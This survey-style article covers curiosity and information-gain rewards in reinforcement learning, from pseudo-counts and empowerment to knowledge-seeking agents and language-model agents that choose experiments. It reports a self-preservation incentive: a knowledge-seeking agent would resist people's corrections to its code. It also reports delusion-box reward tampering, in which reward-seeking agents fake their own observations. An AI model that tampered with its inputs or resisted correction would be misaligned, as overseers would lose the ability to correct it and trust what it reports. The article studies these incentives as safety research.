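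Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replace the count with a pseudo-count. They train a density model, which assigns a probability to each possible screen. If ρ is the probability of a screen before the model trains on it and ρ′ is the probability afterwards, the pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one sighting raises a screen's probability from 1% to 2%, the pseudo-count is 0.98, as if the agent had seen the screen about once before. If the probability rises only from 1% to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99. Screens that resemble familiar ones get high pseudo-counts even when they are strictly new.

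Bellemare and colleagues prove that the information gained about the density model is at most 1/N̂. Their own bonus shrinks more slowly, as 1/√N̂, which they consider an advantage. Kolter and Ng had already proved that no bonus shrinking as fast as 1/N can guarantee near-optimal performance on a task, because the agent stops exploring too soon. By this argument, information gain is too small a bonus for an agent that also has a task to learn. But the density model only describes how often each screen appears, which an agent could know perfectly without knowing what its actions do. The method also needs a powerful density model that updates after every observation, a practical limit noted in the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022).

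Random network distillation gets a similar signal with much less machinery. The designers create a neural network f with random weights and never train it. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the first one's output on the screens the agent has seen, and the reward is its error:

r_intrinsic = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The random network's output has no meaning and serves only as a fixed target for each screen. The second network predicts this target well for familiar screens and badly for strange ones. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the outcome, a model that lacks the capacity or information to fit the target, and training that fails to find a good fit. Only the first indicates novelty, and using a fixed target removes the second and third.

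The relation to EIG is loose. The paper argues by analogy with Bayesian regression that the error estimates the agent's uncertainty, but this is uncertainty about an artificial function of the screen. A television that never repeats a picture can also keep showing the agent unfamiliar screens. According to Hou and colleagues, methods of this kind eventually escape from noise but need a great deal of data.

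### Information gain and disagreement between models

VIME rewards information about the dynamics, meaning the way the environment responds to actions. Its world model is a Bayesian neural network, which stores a mean and a spread for every weight instead of a single value. After each step the agent works out how far the new observation would move this distribution:

r = r_task + η·KL[q(θ; φ′) ‖ q(θ; φ)]

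Here q is the agent's approximate belief about the weights θ. Its means and spreads are φ before the update and φ′ after it, and η has the same role as β. The KL term is the Bayesian surprise, the amount by which the outcome changed the agent's beliefs. Its average over the outcomes the agent expects equals EIG, so VIME's reward approximates EIG, but it can be computed only after the outcome is observed.

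Flipping a coin of unknown bias shows how information gain differs from prediction error. If the agent starts with every possible bias equally likely, the first flip gives about 0.28 bits of information about the bias. After 100 flips that split evenly, the next flip gives about 0.007 bits, although its surprisal is still one bit.

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three control problems that gave a reward only at the goal, such as making a simulated cheetah move forward by more than five units. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal, and agents given a prediction-error bonus also did poorly. Agents using VIME reached it in most runs.

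An agent can represent uncertainty with less compute by training several world models on different samples of its experience and measuring where their predictions disagree. Shyam and colleagues score an action by taking the entropy of the models' averaged prediction and subtracting the average entropy of their separate predictions. This is the second form of EIG, with the models in place of the hypotheses. If two models both give a coin a 50% chance of heads, the score is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If one gives heads a 100% chance and the other gives tails a 100% chance, the score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

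The agent can calculate where its models disagree before it acts, so it can plan a route to those places. Shyam's team tested this on a chain of 50 states, with left and right swapped in about half of them. Their agent had tried every transition after about 15 episodes, while two established methods that did not plan ahead had covered about 40% after 60 episodes. When the researchers added a state with random behaviour, the agent slowed down but still explored the chain.

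*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that applies the idea to camera images. Five small networks predict a compressed version of the next image, and the reward is the variance of their predictions. The agent trains its exploration policy on sequences that its world model generates, then uses the policy to collect new data. The researchers give the agent its task only after this phase. Across 20 simulated control tasks, Plan2Explore nearly matched an agent that had received task rewards from the start.

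Variance between predictions captures information only about the average outcome, so it would miss an action that made the next image more variable without changing its average. If five networks in an ensemble all make the same wrong prediction, the variance is zero and the agent has no reason to check the prediction, just as the agent in the loose-cable example had no reason to run test B.

### Empowerment

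Empowerment rewards influence over what happens next. In state s it is

max over p(a) of I(S′; A | s)

where I is mutual information, A is the agent's action, S′ is the next state, and p(a) is whatever mix of actions makes the quantity largest. Four buttons with four different, reliable effects give two bits. Four buttons that all do the same thing give none, and neither do four buttons with random effects.

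EIG is also a mutual information, but between the outcome and something the agent does not know. Empowerment involves no such unknown, so an agent that completely understands a control panel still receives the full two bits for standing in front of it, and this reward does not shrink as the agent learns. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that several curiosity rewards can favour an uninformative choice. It describes a display that responds to buttons by a rule the agent already knows. Empowerment gives one bit of reward each time the display is ready to respond, even though the agent has nothing to learn from it.

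The table applies the definitions to two sources of noise, assuming that the agent's models train as well as they can.

| Reward | Repeated flips of a fair coin | Television that never repeats a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Stays at one bit | Stays high |
| Prediction error on action-related features | Can stay high if the agent triggers the flips | Can stay high if the agent works the remote |
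| Learning progress | Fades to zero | Fades to zero |
| Exact counts | Fades as 1/√N | Stays at its maximum |
| Pseudo-counts | Fades | Fades if the density model treats the pictures as alike |
| Random network distillation | Fades | Fades if the second network generalises to new pictures |
| Information gain about dynamics | Fades roughly as 1/N | Fades |
| Disagreement between models | Fades | Fades as the models settle on the same average |
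| Empowerment | Zero | Zero, unless the agent can choose the picture |

Papers on newer methods often include a noisy-TV test. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), for instance, bases its reward on learned representations of how states follow one another in time. Its agent reached every square of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a noisy region. That is encouraging, but coverage does not show how long the agent spent in the noisy region.

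### Playing games without a score

The best-known early results come from two 2018 papers that later work still cites. Both papers contain observations that matter for safety.

In a large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested what agents would do with curiosity as their only reward. The study covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two physics simulations, a two-player version of Pong, and the maze with and without a television. The reward was prediction error, calculated on several encodings of the screen. The researchers recorded game scores but did not show them to the agents.

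The curious agent outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games when it used the action-related encoding from Pathak's team, and in 70% when it used an encoding from an untrained random network. Beating a random player is a low bar, but some of the behaviour was impressive. With more computing power, the Mario agent discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

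An agent rewarded for prediction error can score well in Breakout because knocking out bricks earns points and also makes the pattern of bricks more complicated and harder to predict. The researchers suggest that game designers place new things along the path to success, so seeking novelty often coincides with playing well. In a few games it did not, and the agent did worse than random play. Laboratories and computer networks may not be laid out in this helpful way.

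The researchers also removed the signal that tells an agent the game is over, since in some games an agent can score highly just by staying alive. Death became one more event, "to be avoided only if it is boring". The agents did avoid it, because dying sent them back to the beginning, which they could already predict. The same reward would have favoured dying if it had led somewhere new.

### Montezuma's Revenge and the attraction to danger

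In Montezuma's Revenge, the player searches an underground complex for keys and treasure. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Most learning agents had scored close to zero before 2016, when Bellemare and colleagues used pseudo-counts to train an agent that reached 15 rooms.

Burda and colleagues first ran random network distillation without access to the game's score. The agent consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. They then added the score back and ran each experiment for nearly two billion frames. The agent's final score averaged 8,152, compared with 4,753 for human players. The same learning algorithm scored 2,497 without a bonus and 400 with a prediction-error bonus. The best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

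Results on other games were mixed. The agent beat the human average on Venture, with 1,859 points against 1,188, but it found no positive reward in Pitfall! and scored only 8,666 on Private Eye, where people average 69,571. Even in Montezuma's Revenge it struggled with long-term plans. The level has six doors and four single-use keys, and the last room is behind two of the doors. A player therefore has to save two keys for those doors by leaving easier ones shut, and the agent did this only rarely and by accident.

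Under the heading "Dancing with skulls", the paper reports that once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it frequently kept interacting with "potentially dangerous objects". It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The agent behaved similarly in Pitfall!.

The researchers tentatively suggest that dangerous states are rarer in the agent's past experience than safer ones because they are harder to reach. The second network would then have had little practice on them, so its error would stay high and the agent would keep earning a reward for going back. The researchers describe what they saw, but they don't report how often it happened or test the cause with an experiment.

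Other details in the paper fit the explanation. In one recorded game, the bonus spiked when the agent lost a life and when it narrowly escaped an enemy. The design of the reward may also have contributed. The agent's estimate of future score stopped at "game over", but its estimate of future curiosity reward continued into the next game. Burda and colleagues chose this so that the agent would not be too cautious to attempt a difficult manoeuvre that might lead to something new. Dying reduced the curiosity reward only by making the agent replay familiar rooms, which is reasonable in a game that restarts.

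### Newer rewards and comparisons with people

Curiosity methods from 2017 to 2020 are still in use. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares seven curiosity methods with the behaviour of fruit flies, and six of them date from those years. The use of such methods has shifted somewhat from playing games to gathering data. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a curiosity signal from a world model guides a robot towards experiences that will improve its vision. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) reports that curiosity alone cannot complete Game Boy games, which are much more complex than Atari games. It uses curiosity to search the games instead, rewarding an agent for screens unlike any it has seen and collecting the interesting moments it finds. Some of these show game mechanics that the project's main agent did not know about.

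A persistent weakness of curiosity rewards is that most of what an agent can learn is trivial. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot at a desk that explores by hitting the surface at various speeds. It may learn something from each speed, but a person would try opening the drawer instead. SENSEI has GPT-4 pick the more interesting image from pairs taken in the environment, then trains a reward model on those choices. The agent adds this reward to the disagreement reward from Plan2Explore. It mainly seeks interesting situations until it finds one, such as coming across a key, then gives more weight to disagreement and tries new actions there. In simulated dungeons and on a simulated desk, it interacted with objects more than Plan2Explore did. This is one way to decide which unknowns are worth exploring, but something judged interesting may still be unsafe.

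Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared what agents do with what people do. Adults and children played Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes, with no instructions about the goal and no visible score. The researchers also trained agents on two intrinsic rewards and on one reward tailored to the game. They then measured how far each player had progressed through the game's achievements, and calculated three quantities from the record of play:

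- Entropy was the variety of states the player had visited.
- Information gain was the novelty of the player's actions, estimated from how often the player had already tried each action in each state.
- Empowerment was the player's influence over the next state, estimated from the results the player had seen.

Adults outperformed the curious agents on every measure of exploration. Among the human players, progress correlated with entropy (variety) and empowerment (control), but not consistently with information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions in Crafter have no effect. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off while empowerment rose steadily, so entropy may be a better guide early on and empowerment a better one later.

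This is weaker evidence against EIG than it may seem. The study calculates information gain from counts, which gives a first attempt at something useless the same credit as a first attempt at something important. An agent with a good world model would expect to learn little from the useless attempt. Achievements in Crafter also consist largely of making tools and gathering materials, which increase a player's control by design. And a correlation does not show that the players were pursuing entropy or empowerment.

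*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested the combination of curiosity and control in an environment where exploring could be fatal. The grid contained ordinary floor, slippery ice where moves had random results, and lava that ended the episode. An agent that sought only information gain discovered the most states in 10,000 steps, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to learn its probabilities more precisely and slid into the lava. The reward for exploring noise should eventually fade, but it can fade too slowly to keep the agent alive.

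An agent that sought only empowerment never died, because it stayed where it started. Adding the two rewards produced an agent that explored most of the grid and had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths. The benefit was smaller when the agent had to learn its own representation of the grid from images. In the simpler version, the agent's state was only its position and the direction it faced, so the empowerment term protected its ability to move around, but damage to anything else would not have lowered its reward.

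## What an agent that seeks only information would do

The rewards in the previous section only approximate information gain, and many of the agents also had a task. Theorists have avoided both complications by studying an idealized agent with unlimited computing power and no goal except to learn about its environment. Orseau (2011) named it the knowledge-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*.

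Orseau started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible in an environment it knows almost nothing about. AIXI's hypotheses include every environment that a computer program could simulate. If the shortest program for an environment is K bits long, the environment gets a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so a program ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation, then searches all possible sequences of actions and outcomes for the plan with the highest expected reward. Orseau objected that a "teacher" has to define this reward. The knowledge-seeking agent has the same hypotheses and plans in the same way, but it values information instead of reward.

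### Seeking entropy and seeking information

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare two definitions of what such an agent should maximise. Let ν be a possible environment, w(ν) its current probability, and e the whole series of observations that the agent would receive up to its horizon under a policy π. Each environment gives the series a probability ν(e). The agent's overall prediction, ξ(e), is the average of these probabilities weighted by w. An entropy-seeking agent picks the policy with the highest

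V_H(π) = −Σ_e ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e)

and an information-seeking agent picks the policy with the highest

V_I(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) Σ_e ν(e) log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)]

V_H is the entropy of the agent's future observations. V_I is the expected information gain about which environment the agent is in, so it leaves out the part of V_H that comes from noise. If every possible environment is deterministic, the two are equal. Orseau's original agent sought entropy. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter introduced the information-seeking version for environments with randomness in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013).

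*AIXIjs*, by Aslanides, shows the difference in a browser demonstration where an agent moves around a small grid. Each observation is four bits recording whether there is a wall on each side, except on one tile near a corner, which produces random observations. The entropy-seeking agents get stuck on this tile and fail to explore, which is the noisy-TV problem again. If all 16 patterns are equally likely there, V_H counts four bits for every step on the tile and zero for an ordinary square whose walls the agent already knows. The information-seeking agent ignores the tile and explores the rest of the grid. Once it knows that the tile is random, every environment it considers gives the patterns the same probabilities, so ν(e)/ξ(e) is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

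Entropy-seeking can also fail without this kind of noise. Some programs on AIXI's list stop without producing another observation, so the probabilities of the next observation can add up to less than one. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action has a 0.1 probability of returning an observation, which is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. A second action returns 0 with probability 0.5 in both environments. The first action scores 0.43 bits and the second 0.5, so the agent picks the second, which cannot distinguish the environments. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one corrects the scores to 1 bit for the first action and 0 for the second.

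### Predicting actions the agent does not take

AIXI eventually learns how much reward its own policy will bring, but it does not generally learn what other actions would have done. In another AIXIjs demonstration, AIXI starts 99% sure that the squares next to it are traps. The squares are harmless, but AIXI never moves, so it never finds out.

Orseau and colleagues prove that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. The argument is simplest when the prior has finite entropy. The agent cannot expect to gain more information over its lifetime than this entropy, so the gains still available must shrink towards zero. The agent always follows the most informative policy, so when that policy offers almost no information, no other policy can offer more. The environments that still have substantial probability must then make nearly the same predictions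 about every available policy, including those the agent has never tried.

A reward-seeking agent can also seek information. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, which follows an information-seeking policy whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, and otherwise pursues reward. With a suitable discount, the average gap between BayesExp's expected reward and the best possible tends to zero, which is not true of AIXI.

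### Avoiding traps

Orseau and colleagues also prove that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, because a trap ends learning. Suppose an archive contains only three bits of information, which the agent can learn in one step, but the door will lock permanently behind the agent. Outside, it can learn one new bit per step. Over ten steps, going in immediately yields three bits and staying outside yields ten, so the agent stays out for now.

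By the same calculation, this caution is narrow. If the agent's horizon ended at the tenth step, its best plan would be to spend nine steps outside and enter the archive on the last, gaining twelve bits in total. It would also enter if it had nothing left to learn outside.

An information-seeking agent could even be less cautious than AIXI. If it started out 99% sure that the neighbouring squares were traps, staying still would teach it nothing, but stepping onto one would yield at least 0.08 bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no question with a 99% likely answer. It might learn much more if the square turned out to be safe. So the agent would take the step.

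The agent can also avoid only the traps that its hypotheses predict. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under an assumption about the environment, agents that explore thoroughly enough end up destroyed or incapacitated.

### Tampering with its own inputs

An agent that can act on the world may also be able to act on its own sensors. Ring and Orseau (2011) model this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent can write a program for the box that converts the real observation from the world into the one the agent receives.

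A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will start using the box by the time it gives the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds for an average reward of 0.5. Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. An agent that pursues a goal defined by its observations would make the box display success, and one that tries to predict its observations would make it display something easy to predict.

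A knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing by inventing its own observations. It wrote the box's program, so it already knows what the box will display, and seeing the display cannot help it rule out any hypothesis about the world outside the box. Using the box would also block observations that could rule some out. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not consistently use the box, and suggest that it may be the most suitable of the four designs for a generally intelligent machine.

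They present these points as "arguments", not rigorous proofs. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent applies to a version that already knows the true environment, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also measure knowledge by entropy and assume a deterministic world. If the box could generate random numbers, an entropy-seeking agent could feed itself endless noise, while an information-seeking agent would still gain nothing from it. The conclusion also does not automatically extend to the curious agents in the previous section. Their training reinforces whatever raises a number that a program computes, so an agent able to alter that program would have the same incentive to tamper with it as any other reward-seeker.

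Ring and Orseau then suppose that the environment can rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already has maximum reward, so it only needs to stop anything from changing its code. In the case they analyse, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to protect its code, because it has to stay intelligent to keep learning. Survival alone does not achieve its goal, so it continues to explore, though more cautiously. Its designers intended this behaviour, but people are part of the environment that might rewrite its code, so the agent would also have a reason to resist their corrections.

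### Limits on computing its behaviour

Nobody can run the universal version of this agent. Leike and Hutter show that a program can approximate a nearly optimal policy for either kind of knowledge-seeker if the agent has a finite lifetime. The program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on a correct one, but nobody can tell when it has done so. For exactly optimal policies, they prove only a weaker bound, which assumes a machine that can determine whether any given program will halt, something no ordinary computer can do. They expect this bound cannot be improved. AIXIjs avoids these problems by giving its agents a short list of possible gridworlds and searching a sample of future action sequences.

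### Judging an agent by what it could have learned

The theorem about untried actions covers only actions the agent can still take. If an early choice made an action impossible, the agent may predict the results of all its remaining actions perfectly and never learn what the lost one would have revealed. In their October 2026 paper, Viteri and colleagues propose a criterion that counts such losses.

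One way to compare two policies is to ask whether a decoder can turn the history of actions and observations from one into the history the other would have produced from the start. A decoder is a rule that can include random choices but cannot depend on which possible world is the real one. For the four-fault machine, an agent that has run tests A and A′ knows the fault, so it can work out what B would have shown. It can also imitate the noisy test C by reversing A's result one time in ten. An agent that has run only C cannot recover A's result with certainty. Tests A and B cannot be ranked against each other, because neither result is enough to reproduce the other.

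If policy π runs for t steps and policy ρ for n, the error in reproducing ρ's history is

δ = inf_G sup_Q d(G(π's history in Q), ρ's history in Q)

where G is a decoder, Q is a possible world, and d is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The formula takes the best decoder and tests it in the world where it does worst. Policy π explores at least as well as ρ if, for every n, a large enough t can bring the error as close to zero as desired. It explores strictly better if the reverse is false. The error also has a practical meaning. If someone makes a decision worth between 0 and 1, using the reproduced history instead of the real one lowers their best expected payoff by at most δ.

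### The alarm that may never ring

Viteri and colleagues apply the criterion to a machine whose alarm may ring once, at a time the agent doesn't know, or never. When the machine starts, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting it and playing with it. If the agent inspects, the machine shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off its display. If the agent plays, the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and colours, following a partly random rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm either way.

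Inspecting is better than playing by the criterion. From the results of inspecting, a decoder can reproduce everything that playing would have shown, by generating the display's output from the known rule and copying the alarm observations. Playing does not allow the reverse, because however long the agent has played without hearing the alarm, its history fits both a world where the alarm never rings and one where it rings later. A decoder has to give the same answer in both worlds, so it will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. If the agent inspects with probability s, its error in reproducing the inspection result is exactly (1 − s)/2.

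Several of the rewards from the previous section favour playing. A pseudo-count bonus rewards the display's variety, and every policy that maximises this bonus over 64 or more steps skips the inspection. Empowerment rewards the ability to change the digit. The entropy-seeking agents from AIXIjs get more reward from the random colours. Orseau and colleagues had already noticed this attraction to noise, but the new paper proves that it determines every optimal policy here, however little the agent discounts the future.

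The paper tests three more objectives in separate small environments, each with one action that reveals an unknown bit. The maximum occupancy principle rewards variety in actions and in the states that follow. State-visitation entropy rewards an even spread of time across states. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") rewards an agent for learning skills that an observer could tell apart.

| Reward | Environment | What the best policies do | Error |
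|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count bonus, 64 or more steps | Alarm | Skip inspection | 1/2 |
| Entropy-seeking, discounted | Alarm | Skip inspection | 1/2 |
| Empowerment, discounted or averaged over time | Alarm | Skip inspection | 1/2 |
| Maximum occupancy, discounted | Five states | Read the bit one time in three | 1/3 |
| State-visitation entropy, discounted | Three states | Never read the bit | 1/2 |
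| DIAYN | Five states | Read the bit at most half the time | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Information gain, discounted | Alarm | Inspect | 0 |
| Information gain, undiscounted | Alarm | Any policy is equally good | 0 to 1/2 |

The result is weaker for compression progress. For any fixed compressor, Viteri and colleagues can construct a two-button environment in which at least one of the best policies never learns the unknown bit.

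The last row of the table is surprising because the ideal agent also measures information gain. The agent gives a probability of one half to the alarm never ringing, a quarter to it ringing at the first opportunity, an eighth to the second, and so on, so it starts with two bits of uncertainty. Inspecting removes one bit immediately. But an agent that plays will also hear any alarm eventually, and its remaining uncertainty approaches zero during a long silence. Both policies therefore gain two bits in the long run. With a discount, inspecting scores higher because the information arrives sooner.

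### Learning three bits slowly or four at once

A second example shows that it matters how an agent measures changes in its beliefs. There are sixteen equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. One initial action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one per step, and makes the fourth impossible to learn.

Viteri and colleagues compare four rewards. The first is information gain, and the other three measure how far the probability of each world moves from its old value q to its new value p. The Brier reward sums (p − q)², the Hellinger reward sums (√p − √q)², and the absolute reward sums |p − q|. Orseau and colleagues proposed the Hellinger and absolute rewards for knowledge-seeking agents in 2013.

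| Reward, undiscounted | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

The absolute reward is the total change in probability across all the worlds. When the agent learns one bit, half of the remaining worlds lose all their probability and the other half double theirs. The total change is 1, so learning three bits one at a time earns 3. If the agent learns everything at once, fifteen worlds lose 1/16 each and the true one gains 15/16, which earns only 1.88. Under both the absolute and Hellinger rewards, the agent earns more from the slower, less informative choice with any discount factor of 0.9 or more.

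Expected information gain avoids this problem because its total does not depend on the route the agent takes. The Brier reward has a similar property. The other two reward movement along the way, so an agent can score higher by taking a longer route to less knowledge. Both favoured inspecting the alarm, so a reward can succeed in that example and still have this problem.

### When total information gain is enough

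The paper proves that if the number of possible worlds is finite and the prior gives each of them some probability, a policy that explores strictly better than another has a strictly higher expected total of undiscounted information gain. If any available policies can reproduce every other policy's history, those policies and no others have the highest expected total. The same is true of the Brier reward.

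The proof requires the least likely world to have some fixed probability a. If a decoder's average error across worlds is ε, its error in any single world is at most ε/a. With sixteen equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.1% means an error of at most 1.6% in any one of them. The alarm has infinitely many possible delays, with probabilities that shrink towards zero, so the average error doesn't limit the error in every world this way. A playing agent's average error approaches zero over time, but there is always some later alarm for which the error is still one half. The paper extends the guarantee to some infinite sets of worlds under stronger conditions.

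Discounting, which favoured inspection in the alarm example, can undo the guarantee. Suppose an agent must make an irreversible choice between learning one bit now and waiting ten steps to learn both that bit and a second one. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70 bits, so the agent takes the single bit now and never learns the second.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that increases with every strict improvement in exploration, even with infinitely many worlds. They list enough possible histories to represent everything the agent could have observed and give each a weight. The score is 1 minus the total weighted error in reproducing those histories. However, they prove that no general algorithm can calculate such a score for every computable policy. For example, a policy could simulate a program and reveal an unknown bit only if the program halts. Its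 score would be high if the program halts and low if it never does, so an algorithm that could calculate the score would solve the halting problem. Even if the score could be calculated, complete exploration would remain impossible in some environments, because an agent can learn one thing there only by giving up the chance to learn another.

A simplified, computable version of the score has had mixed results. The researchers calculated the best three-step policies for 22 small sets of worlds, then measured the policies' errors in reproducing four-step histories. In 18 cases, policies that minimised the average error on three-step histories did better than policies that maximised the Brier reward. They did worse in two cases and about the same in two. The researchers designed these comparisons after inspecting the cases. An earlier benchmark of ten cases, with success criteria set in advance,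 produced five ties with the Brier reward, five losses to it and no wins.

The researchers found all of these policies without training, by supplying the exact rules of each possible world and solving for the best policy. The theorems also concern policies that maximise a reward exactly. A trained agent may never find such a policy, so it might inspect the alarm when the reward favours playing, or fail to inspect it when the reward favours inspection.

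## Language-model agents that choose experiments

Every calculation so far has started from a list of hypotheses that somebody had already written. A language model can write that list. Given a description of a broken machine, it can suggest causes, such as a loose cable or a worn bearing, and propose tests. It is less reliable at assigning probabilities to its suggestions, and expected information gain (EIG) depends on those probabilities. Researchers have built two kinds of system to deal with this weakness. In one, the language model only supplies ideas, and a separate statistical program calculates the probabilities. In the other, a program computes EIG from the language model's own answers.

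### Separate programs that compute the score

Bayesian Model Discovery, the equation-finding system from Yuh and colleagues, is of the first kind. Each round, the language model first reads the measurements so far and proposes several equations. A numerical program fits the constants in each equation and calculates its evidence, which is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over the values of the constants that seemed plausible before the data were collected. An equation flexible enough to fit almost anything spreads its probability across many possible results, so it has less evidence. The program converts the evidence into a probability for each equation, searches the allowed conditions for the experiment with the highest EIG, and runs it. It then refits the equations, updates their probabilities, and sends these and the remaining errors back to the language model, which proposes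 more equations. The system keeps only a fixed number of equations, those with the most evidence.

In one run, the first list of equations did not include the correct law, 1 − e^(−kx). The language model proposed it after nine measurements, and it immediately ranked first. Another equation later ranked above it for a while, but the correct law then returned to first place.

Yuh and colleagues tested the system with Claude Opus 5.5 on four sets of simulated problems, including enzyme chemistry and altered laws of physics. They hid the names of the variables, and on three of the sets they also withheld the task descriptions, which made it harder for the language model to recall a law from a textbook. On all four sets, the system finished with lower prediction error than both earlier scientific agents running on the same model and the model choosing experiments and predicting results by itself.

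A second test separated the contributions of the two parts. Every method got the same 20 random measurements and the same 12 candidate equations, one of which was correct. Relative to an error of 1 for the language model's direct predictions, the error was 0.61 when the language model picked an equation and its constants, 0.37 when the program fitted the constants of that same equation, and 0.21 when the program also picked the equation. The language model chose the correct equation 79% of the time, against 85% for the program, but it did better than the program on the altered laws of physics (90% against 79%).

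Murphy's Model Discovery Agent runs a similar loop with GPT-5.6 Luna. It replaces EIG with an approximation that takes less compute, the amount by which the candidates' predictions disagree. On simulated enzyme reactions, the agent started with three measurements and chose 22 more. With the same number of measurements, it generally predicted results under new conditions better than an earlier agent, LLM-AutoSciLab. After 15 measurements on a standard reaction, its error was 0.0002, against 0.011 for LLM-AutoSciLab. It did worse on a reaction with an unusual rate law, where its error after 15 measurements was 0.115, against 0.018 for LLM-AutoSciLab, and so missed the pass mark of 0.05.

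Murphy also tested the agent on 30 simulated diabetes patients. For each patient, the agent saw two six-hour episodes and chose four more from 48 combinations of meals and insulin doses. It then predicted blood sugar more accurately than the other methods. One of these was a language model given the agent's measurements, so at least part of the agent's advantage comes from fitting equations well rather than from choosing good experiments.

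### Scores from the language model's own answers

Many problems have no equation to fit. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses one such problem, the game of Twenty Questions, in which the agent must identify a hidden person, animal or thing by asking yes-or-no questions.

Suppose it already knows that the person is a man born in the 20th century. The language model lists people who fit, such as Barack Obama, Steve Irwin, Hugh Laurie, Banksy and Elvis Presley. A surrounding program discards anyone who conflicts with an earlier answer and gives the others equal probabilities. The language model then suggests several questions. For each question and each person on the list, the program reads off the probability that the language model assigns to "yes". That is enough to calculate the second form of EIG, which the researchers illustrate with these numbers:

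| Question | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Entropy if the person were known | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The agent asks whether the person is European, adds the answer to its record, and starts again. The question about metal resembles the faulty machine's random numbers, because its answer would be hard to predict even if the agent knew who the person was. Earlier systems for language models scored questions only by the entropy of the answer, so they would have rated the metal question almost as highly as the one about Europe.

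Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on identifying hidden targets by asking questions, which another language model answered. There were 100 targets in each of three categories. When prompted to ask informative questions, GPT-4o identified 45 of the 100 celebrities. Choosing questions by the entropy of the answer raised this to 64, and choosing them by EIG raised it to 86. Averaged over all models and categories, the success rate was 37 percentage points higher with EIG than with prompting alone.

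Most of this gain disappeared when the researchers removed parts of the surrounding program. Without the step that discards candidates conflicting with earlier answers, GPT-4o's score on animals fell from 93 to 25, because it kept naming animals already ruled out and settled on a few candidates too soon. In another version, GPT-4o chose the question it judged most informative from those proposed. It found only 50 of the celebrities this way, so it could propose good questions but not reliably pick the best one.

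Performance also depends on which probabilities the program requests. A language model can more easily estimate how likely a "yes" is if the person is Elvis Presley than assign probabilities to every possible person after a "yes". With a score built from the second kind of estimate, GPT-4o found 55 celebrities.

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4o a dataset but no target to find, and lets it decide what to investigate. The model proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs Python code to test it on the data, and interprets the output. The reward depends on the Bayesian surprise of the result.

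To measure how far the language model's belief moved, the program asks it several times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the result. If eight of ten answers are "true" beforehand, the belief is (1 + 8)/(2 + 10), or 75%. The program then pools both sets of answers, so if only one of ten is "true" afterwards, the belief falls to (1 + 9)/(2 + 20), or 45%. The surprise is about 3.5 bits. The search gives a reward of 1 because the belief crossed 50%, regardless of the size of the surprise. Going from six "true" answers to ten would raise the belief from 58% to 77% but bring no reward.

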